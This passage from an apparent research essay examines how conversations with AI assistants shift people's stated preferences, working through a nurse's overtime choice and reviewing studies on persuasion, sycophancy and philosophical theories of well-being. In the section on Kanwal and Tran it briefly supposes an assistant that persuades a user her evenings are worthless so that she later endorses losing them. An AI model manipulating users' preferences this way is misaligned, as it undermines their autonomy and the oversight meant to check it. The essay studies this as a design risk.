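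These figures are harder to interpret because the chatbot argued for leniency only when someone had given a high rating, and an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one even without any argument. The unrelated scenarios don't fully correct for this, because they include both high and low first ratings, whose changes can cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

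Ratings changed little after the unrelated chats, which did not discuss the scenario. Because participants in those chats talked about cats rather than the manager's decision, the comparison can't show how neutral reflection would have affected ratings. Participants found the persuasive and unrelated chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. That inference is shaky, since people can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it.

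These shifts lasted two weeks, while those in the study by Rahman and colleagues were hard to detect after six minutes. This may be because persuasion works better than open discussion. But the studies also asked different questions. Teng and colleagues asked about the same scenarios that people had discussed, while Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after a new dilemma. The nurse's case has something in common with each study. Her assistant would have no position to promote, as in open discussion, but it would discuss and later ask about the same specific trade-off, as Teng and colleagues did.

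### How talking with an AI changes whom people want to talk to

An AI-led reflection can also change how much someone wants to confide in an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which people chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked with an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human.

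Most of this gap came from the human conversations. About 68% of the people assigned to an AI had wanted one at first, and that share barely rose. Among those assigned to a human, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The comparison is rough because the second question was about a future experience, but talking to a stranger seems to have changed more people's preferences than talking to an AI.

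A longer experiment, run with OpenAI, gives better evidence of a move toward AI. For 28 days, people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. The researchers analyzed 981 people. These are the percentages who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues:

| Assigned subject | At the start | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
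| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Across all three groups, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People answered separately about humans and AI, so they could choose both.

The shift toward AI was about 13 percentage points larger in the personal conversation group than in the impersonal group, and about 11 points larger in the open-ended group. But the groups differed at the start by more than we would expect from random assignment. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, and those who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have been more likely to drop out of the personal group. Participants also answered the final question as the month of daily conversations ended, so we don't know whether their new preferences lasted.

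The five-minute experiments are another reason to distrust users' ratings. People rated the AI more highly than the human only if they had wanted an AI in the first place. Yet when Shi and colleagues had a language model score the AI's messages for empathy, the messages were equally empathic whether or not people had wanted an AI. People's expectations seem to have influenced their ratings more than the AI's messages did.

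### Comparing an AI coach with a written questionnaire

Unlike these experiments, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) shows whether an AI adds anything to ordinary reflection. The researchers randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three career goals in one of three ways. One group talked with an AI coach for about 22 minutes. Another spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions on similar topics, including what energized them and whether each goal was something they wanted or only felt they should do. The third group just typed in their goals.

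Two weeks later, the 323 people remaining in the analysis rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.45 with the AI coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. The AI group did significantly better than the group with no support (by 0.33 standard deviations), but its advantage over the questionnaire group (0.08) was not significant. Taken at face value, the averages imply that written questions alone produced about three quarters of the AI's benefit, but the trial was too small to be sure. The questionnaire's advantage over no support was not statistically significant, and the AI's true advantage over the questionnaire could be as large as a third of a standard deviation.

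The AI coach led people to set more specific goals and made them feel more accountable for their progress. Neither the coach nor the questionnaire increased self-concordance, which is how far people pursue a goal out of their own interests and values instead of guilt or outside pressure. So there is no sign that either kind of reflection brought people closer to what they really wanted, perhaps because everyone chose their own goals.

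Feeling accountable could make a preference look more stable than it is. Suppose the nurse tells her assistant that she will cut her overtime, and it says it will check on her in two weeks. She may decline shifts so that she has something good to report. If the assistant takes the declined shifts as proof that she values her evenings, it is partly measuring her wish not to disappoint the assistant.

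### An AI agent for end-of-life decisions

In Sim, Quek and colleagues' *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026), 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained an AI agent to decide about resuscitation on their behalf. They first recorded the daily activities that mattered to them, their goals for care, and how much pain and cost they would accept to live longer. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each one, they said whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons. They could revise their recorded preferences between scenarios.

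Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one preference. The activities they valued stayed mostly the same, while their goals for care and their limits on pain and cost changed more. Each round described a new situation, so these changes don't show that their preferences were unstable. Someone may reasonably accept less pain after reading about a patient confined to bed. The study would have had to repeat a scenario to measure stability, and include a group that saw the scenarios without the agent to measure its influence.

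People said that the agent's recommendation matched what they wanted in 65 of 75 cases (87%). That figure overstates the agent's accuracy, because its recommendation matched the person's own first choice in only 56 cases (75%). In the other 19 it recommended the opposite, and in nine of those the person then agreed with it. They may have learned something from its reasons, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation. Sim and colleagues could detect these changes only because they had recorded each choice before showing the recommendation.

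### Separating three sources of influence

If the nurse's answer changes after talking with an AI, the cause could be the act of reflecting, the considerations that the system selected, or its agreement with her. A researcher can separate these with different comparison groups:

| Source of influence | One group | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | Answers written questions without an AI | Does an unrelated task for the same time |
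| The considerations selected | Talks with a neutral AI that raises free evenings | Talks with the same AI, which raises pay instead |
| Agreement | Talks with an AI that supports the nurse's first answer | Talks with a neutral AI that raises the same points |

Only the trial of career goals included a written-reflection group. Rahman and colleagues had no such group, so they can't tell how much of the shift they found would have happened if people had thought about the dilemma alone.

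The considerations an AI raises matter because even a neutral AI has to bring up something first. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, each model gave very similar replies to different people, whose own messages varied far more. Some of that similarity is expected when one model discusses the same dilemma many times, but it suggests that the model strongly influenced what people considered. People's advice also shared more words with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested this kind of influence more directly, using chatbots that seemed neutral but framed the US budget around a value such as fiscal conservatism. Rahman and colleagues cite it as evidence that a chatbot can change preferences even when instructed to stay neutral.

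The back-and-forth may have an effect beyond that of the considerations it raises. Rahman and colleagues describe research on biased writing assistants in which an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions presented as fixed text did. A researcher could test this by having some nurses read the transcript of another nurse's conversation, so that they see the same considerations without taking part.

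Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree too readily. To isolate it, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that supports the user's views with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. Two of its studies add an AI that challenges the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares a control group with users of an ordinary AI and users of a more sycophantic one. Including the ordinary AI is useful because a commercial model may already agree with people more than a neutral one would.

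The chatbot in the study by Teng and colleagues argued against nearly everyone's first answer, so agreement with users can't explain the study's results. Agreement could have contributed in the month-long study by Shi and colleagues, where people whose AI validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end, even after accounting for their first preference. But they may have received more validation because they already trusted the AI enough to tell it their problems. One person who trained the resuscitation agent said it "just followed what I want."

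An AI system that agrees with each person would push people with opposing leanings in opposite directions, which a group's average can hide. So the researcher should check whether people moved further in the direction they already leaned or their answers spread out.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers some evidence of such spreading. It analyzed 4,088 conversations in which people discussed 65 policy questions with an AI for about ten minutes. Opinions were more spread out after these conversations, but less spread out after human-led deliberative polls on the same questions. The polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, which the AI conversations did not. The AI's agreement with people is one possible reason, but the polls also gave participants much more time and brought them together with people who disagreed with them.

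The three comparisons in the table need five groups, since one neutral-AI group can serve in two comparisons. With 200 nurses per group, a researcher would need to recruit 1,000 and ask them all again some weeks later. The goal-setting trial comes closest to this design because it had a written-reflection group and a two-week follow-up, but it measured progress toward goals and the reasons for pursuing them, not whether people's values had changed.

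## Which answer to record when reflection has changed it

An experiment with 1,000 nurses could show how far an AI's questions move people on average, but it would not settle what an assistant should store for one nurse who said 40 before the conversation and 65 after. That depends partly on which answer ought to count, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What she would want if she knew more

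Informed-desire theories hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she understood her options, not on what she wants now. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who compared two options by asking which one a person fully acquainted with both would prefer.

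Richard Brandt's version, from 1979, comes closest to describing a reflection step. He called it "cognitive psychotherapy", though he didn't mean ordinary therapy. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. He excluded influence from someone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation.

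Brandt's test supports recording the nurse's 65 instead of her earlier 40 if she changed her answer because she saw what overtime pays after tax, but not if she changed it because the assistant called extra shifts "responsible" and praised her for considering them.

Some desires also pass the test even though they seem to be poor guides. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no information can remove them, and he counted these as rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then be eating rationally. He suggests a third category, for desires that information neither weakens nor strengthens. A nurse's answer of 40 might belong there if seeing every payslip neither changed it nor gave her a reason for it.

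Sobel (1994) had argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that theories of this kind are unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, outlines the problem. To compare two lives, the fully informed person may have to experience both. If she lives them one after the other and remembers the first, her second life will differ from the one the nurse would have led without those memories. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge them differently from inside each one, and it is unclear which judgment should count.

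Connie Rosati made two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. The first is that a person may not care what her fully informed self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate lover would. The second is that fully appreciating very different lives requires different sensibilities, and anyone able to appreciate them all would be so changeable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference.

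Both objections apply mainly to *full* information. Norlin suggests a weaker standard, such as everything the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. An assistant could help create those conditions by asking the nurse on a day off, with a payslip in front of her.

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good for us should want to correct them. We change the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch *made* it three o'clock, there would be nothing to fix. Likewise, if the nurse's wants settle what is good for her, there is no separate truth that better-informed wants could match more accurately. Enoch takes this problem as a reason to doubt the whole approach, not as a reason to rely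 on people's actual desires, which he thinks give plainly wrong answers.

Sobel replies that information helps people want the thing as it really is. A careful test of someone's favorite ice cream would vary the order of the flavors, in case toothpaste had spoiled the first taste. This improves the test even though only her own liking can make a flavor her favorite. The title of Enoch's response, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, suggests that he remained unconvinced. But Sobel's reply supports a modest and fairly safe use of a reflection step, which is to correct the nurse's beliefs about her shifts and let her decide what she wants.

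### Values that fit into one life

In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Valerie Tiberius starts from values instead of desires. Under her value-fulfillment theory, people's lives go well to the extent that they fulfill values that suit their emotions, that can be fulfilled together, and that they see as making their lives go well. Her example is Bob, who values both work and family. He would probably be worse off if he gave up either for the other, because working constantly would damage his health and relationships and might not improve his work.

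On this theory, the exact number the nurse gives, 40 or 65, should matter less to an assistant than whether she could live with the result, given everything else she values. If 65 means so many night shifts that she sleeps badly and stops seeing her friends, it fits poorly with her other aims. There may also be no single correct number. Tiberius thinks each person has a set of possible lives that are about equally good, so the nurse might do equally well anywhere between 45 and 55.

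Values also need some stability, because nobody can succeed at an aim that she keeps dropping. But Tiberius thinks values can be too stable, and that deciding when to change them is a difficult practical question. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her later book, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, notes that her theory is less clear about what to do when someone's judgment and feelings conflict. If the nurse sincerely judges that she should earn more but dreads every night shift, the dread could be an obstacle to what she values or a sign that she doesn't really value the money.

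Tiberius (2005) also thinks that people can reflect too much. *Wisdom and Perspective* discusses Ruben Iglesias, a vice president in a novel who is held hostage in his own house. When his captors let him into the garden after months indoors, he smells the flowers and resolves to look after his plants. His new perspective teaches him something his career had hidden, but he shouldn't spend the rest of his life smelling flowers. Tiberius argues that people learn what is valuable partly by being absorbed in it, which they can't do while asking whether it is worthwhile. She still thinks never reflecting would be a mistake, because people need to check that their commitments fit together.

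Her 2008 book *The Reflective Life* develops the point. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of the virtues it defends is attentional flexibility, which includes knowing when not to reflect. An assistant that questioned the nurse before every shift would therefore harm her slightly, even if each question were fair. It could learn more by asking her for a number after she has worked the new pattern for a month.

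### The answer she gives unprompted, or the one she gives later

Some philosophers defend relying on actual desires. In 1999, Mark Murphy argued for a "simple" theory that ignores what people would want under other conditions. An assistant that follows this theory records the nurse's unprompted answer. It doesn't have to guess what she would say under other conditions, and whoever writes the questions has less power. The theory's weakness is that actual desires can rest on mistakes, as in the case of the doomed marriage. The nurse's unprompted 40 may come from a mistake about tax.

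Others look to the later self. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so developers should also control *how* those wants change. One of their constraints is reflective endorsement. They write τ for everything that happens between a person and an AI system up to some final time T, including how her preferences change along the way, and θ_T for her preferences at that time. The system's behavior is acceptable only if

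D(τ; θ_T) < ε

D measures how dissatisfied she is at time T with what happened, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. D is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative to what the system did.

The result depends on T, which Kanwal and Tran acknowledge by calling the constraint "horizon-relative". Suppose the assistant starts booking shifts at 65 in March. The nurse approves that evening, so the bookings pass. In June she is tired and wishes she had kept her evenings, so the same bookings fail. By December the extra money has paid for a new roof and she approves again, so they pass. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment, but someone would still have to choose the period.

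An assistant could also pass by changing the person who judges it. If it spent a year persuading the nurse that her evenings were worthless, in December she would endorse having lost them. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate limit on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences, compared with where they would have gone under some baseline. Designers must also choose that baseline, for which Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

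We also can't always use the nurse's preferences to choose between her earlier and later selves. She might come to prefer whichever life she is leading, valuing money when she works long hours and free time when she doesn't. We would then still have to decide which of her preferences to use, a problem that *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* raises.

Keswani and colleagues ask, about their kidney study, whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of these. They think the answer depends on why the person changed. They would favor the earlier preference if the person had grown tired, and the later one if the person had come to understand better what matters. Choices alone can't show why someone changed, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

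### A procedure for one person

None of these theories lets us choose which answer to record from the numbers alone, but they suggest what a record should contain. The six-step procedure below is a proposal, and the evidence supports some steps much better than others.

The assistant records an answer before any prompting, as Sim and colleagues did with their resuscitation agent, so that it can see whether reflection changed anything. It should ask only for a number, because people who describe their preferences too early may describe them worse later. If it has time, it should ask again a few days later, still before the reflection, to get a rough idea of how much this nurse's answers vary.

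The reflection then begins with concrete choices, such as three real shifts she could accept or decline, before moving to open questions. The main support for this order is the experiment with cars and phones by Hauser and colleagues. It is a reasonable guess that the same order works for working hours.

Third, the assistant keeps its prompts and the transcript. This is mostly a matter of judgment, since nobody has shown that a transcript makes the stored answer better. Without the transcript, though, nobody, including the nurse, can check whether she changed her mind after learning a fact or after hearing four questions in a row about her mortgage. Kanwal and Tran separate what an AI system does from how it frames options and asks for input, so that designers can tell which of the two caused a change. An exact record also protects her from being misquoted, which matters because people often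 accept and defend answers they never gave.

The fourth step is to wait. There is good evidence for waiting but only poor evidence for any particular delay. The shift that Simon and colleagues saw in job ratings had nearly disappeared within a week, but much of the shift that Strandberg and colleagues produced in political answers lasted longer, so a week can be too short. Four weeks is a compromise. For a decision that will bind her for years, the assistant should ask once more after several months.

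Fifth, the assistant asks the original question again in the same words, without reminding her of the conversation or her earlier answers. This step has the most direct support. In the study by Benjamin and colleagues, most of the circular preferences that students had removed were back when the researchers asked again weeks later.

The assistant waits until then to show her all her answers, with their dates and any facts she learned, and to ask which one it should use. It should let her pick a different number or say she doesn't know, as some students in that study did.

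Her confirmation doesn't prove that the record is right, since people can fail to notice even that their answer has been altered. Giving her the last word is an ethical judgment that she should decide because it is her life. When she answers "Which of these answers do you want me to follow?", she is choosing which preference should govern her life, rather than stating a preference as she did when answering "How much does income matter to you?" She can also reconsider Brandt's facts at this step. If she has forgotten the tax figures, she can take them into account now without affecting the unprompted answer she has already given.

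If she never replies, the assistant should use her latest unprompted answer and mark it as unconfirmed. That default is also a judgment.

### How far one person's answers drift

Before interpreting a change, the assistant needs to know how much nurses' answers change without any reflection. Suppose that answers to its question have a standard deviation of 15 points across nurses, and that answers given four weeks apart with no prompting correlate at r = 0.8. If the spread is the same both times, then

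standard deviation of the change = 15 × √(2(1 − r)) = 15 × √0.4 ≈ 9.5

If the changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 × 9.5 ≈ 19 points in either direction. The width of this band depends heavily on r:

| Correlation between unprompted answers | Standard deviation of the change | 95% of changes fall within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 13 points |
| 0.8 | 9.5 | 19 points |
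| 0.6 | 13.4 | 26 points |

The 15 and the 0.8 are invented. A company would have to measure both by asking a few hundred users the same question twice, and the delay should match the one in the procedure. A correlation from a long questionnaire would probably be too high for a single slider.

A nurse whose first answer is far from the average also tends to drift toward it. If nurses average 50, the best prediction for one who said 40 is 50 + 0.8 × (40 − 50) = 42. About 95% of such nurses would then answer between 24 and 60 the second time, compared with 21 to 59 if we ignore the drift. The difference is small here but would be larger for someone who started at 5 or 95.

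About 500 of 10,000 users would land outside the band by chance, so a change that large doesn't prove that a preference has changed. Most real changes of 10 points would fall inside the band and go unnoticed. The band also describes nurses in general, and some people vary far more than others. If this nurse had said 40 on Monday and 58 on Thursday before any reflection, the assistant should be more cautious about treating a change of 20 as a new preference.

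### Three nurses who start at 40

Here are three sequences of answers, given before the reflection, right after it and four weeks later:

| Answers | Change right after | Change after four weeks | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 → 55 → 42 | 15 | 2 | 41 |
| 40 → 65 → 63 | 25 | 23 | 63, with a range of 40 to 63 |
| 40 → 65 → 44 | 25 | 4 | 42 |

In the **40 → 55 → 42** case, the first change is inside the 19-point band, but the questions could still have caused it, because people probably vary less over twenty minutes than over four weeks. This makes little difference to the record, since she ended up 2 points from where she began. The assistant should store 41, the average of her two unprompted answers, because an average of two noisy answers is more reliable than either. It can use that number for routine shifts without special caution and keep the 55 in the history.

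**40 → 65 → 63.** Both changes from 40 are outside the band. Only about one nurse in 65 would move by 23 points or more without a cause. But the reflection may not be the cause, since this nurse has no comparison group and her landlord may have raised the rent in the second week. The assistant should ask her what has happened since, and check the transcript for slanted questions, which can also cause a lasting change.

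The assistant should store 63 if she confirms it, but keep 40 as the other end of a range until she has given another unprompted answer near 63. Within that range, it can act alone whenever both numbers lead to the same decision. Suppose it scores each shift from 0 to 10 for pay and for the cost to her free time, and accepts a shift if

weight × pay > (100 − weight) × cost

| Shift | Pay | Cost | At 40 | At 63 | What the assistant does |
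|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday at double pay | 9 | 5 | Accept (360 > 300) | Accept (567 > 185) | Accepts |
| Ordinary Tuesday night | 5 | 5 | Decline (200 < 300) | Accept (315 > 185) | Asks her |
| Her daughter's birthday | 5 | 10 | Decline (200 < 600) | Decline (315 < 370) | Declines |

This follows Kanwal and Tran's advice to keep a person's options open while her preferences are uncertain. They also discuss a stricter rule from earlier work, which lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might have. They think this rule would often lead the system to do nothing. Here the assistant has a better option than doing nothing, because it can send her a message.

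Her full record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording, with 0 for only free time and 100 for only income |
| March 2, unprompted | 40 |
| March 2, after reflection | 65, with the prompts, the transcript and the version of the AI |
| March 30, unprompted | 63 |
| Reason, in her words | "Overtime pays more than I thought, and the roof won't last." |
| Other changes since March 2 | None that she knows of |
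| Confirmation | Saw all three answers on March 30 and chose 63 |
| Used for routine shifts | 63, asking her when 40 would give a different decision |
| Never decided without her | New contracts, permanent changes of hours |
| Next unprompted question | June 29 |

**40 → 65 → 44.** The rise of 25 points and the later fall of 21 are both larger than the band, so the conversation probably moved her and most of the effect then wore off. The assistant should store 42, the average of her unprompted answers, and use it for routine shifts. Because one conversation can move her a long way, the assistant should suggest that she wait if she is about to sign a contract on the evening of another one.

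Even so, the 65 may have been the better answer. Perhaps she saw clearly in March that she needed the money, and by April had slipped back into declining shifts because it was easier. She would then be like Ruben Iglesias a month after his release, when the plants need watering and he is late for a meeting. If she sees all three numbers and chooses 65, the assistant should follow it as an instruction, and check again sooner than usual because she will be working against her everyday inclination. Murphy's theory would favor the 44 and Brandt's might favor the 65, but she can choose a number without deciding which theory is right.

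### Costs and objections

The procedure's extra questions take her seconds, but the reflection takes twenty minutes and the review perhaps five more. People also tire of such requests, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants seemed to. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, and the same principle applies here. All six steps are worth doing for a preference that governs a year of shifts, but an assistant choosing background music can just store the first answer.

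Privacy is a harder problem. A transcript about income and free time may reveal debts, an illness or a failing marriage, and the nurse's employer might want to read it. She could keep the transcript on her own device, or delete it after confirming the record and leave only a one-line reason that she has approved. But then nobody could later check whether the conversation was slanted. A compromise is to keep the assistant's questions and delete her replies, though some of the questions will repeat what she said. How much to keep depends on who else could get the file.

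She may also repeat her earlier answers from memory. If she remembers saying 40, she may say 42 a month later to be consistent, and the assistant will overestimate how stable her preference is. If she remembers the 65 instead, a fading change will look like a lasting one. Waiting and hiding the old answers should help, but people easily remember a round number. Keswani and colleagues disguised their repeated questions by shuffling them. The assistant could instead add a few new shifts for her to accept or decline at the four-week check. If she says 63 but declines every shift she would accept only if that number were accurate, she may just be remembering it. The assistant should still ask the original question, since people can give different answers when the format changes.

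Some decisions can't wait four weeks. Suppose a hospital offers her a permanent contract with more nights and wants a reply by Friday. The assistant can check whether 40 and 65 lead to the same choice. If they do, waiting wouldn't have helped much. Otherwise, it should tell her and look for ways to keep both options open, such as a trial period or a few more days. If neither is possible, she has to choose. She could sleep on it and answer again in the morning, although no evidence shows that one night is enough for the effect of a conversation to fade.

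The same problem is more serious in a hospital. A patient with heart failure may need to decide about resuscitation this afternoon, and may be unconscious before anyone can ask her again. If she understands the decision, her doctor has to follow the answer she gives today. The doctor can still record what she said before they discussed it, what she learned from the discussion, and when she last confirmed her wishes. If she is awake the next morning, the doctor can ask again.
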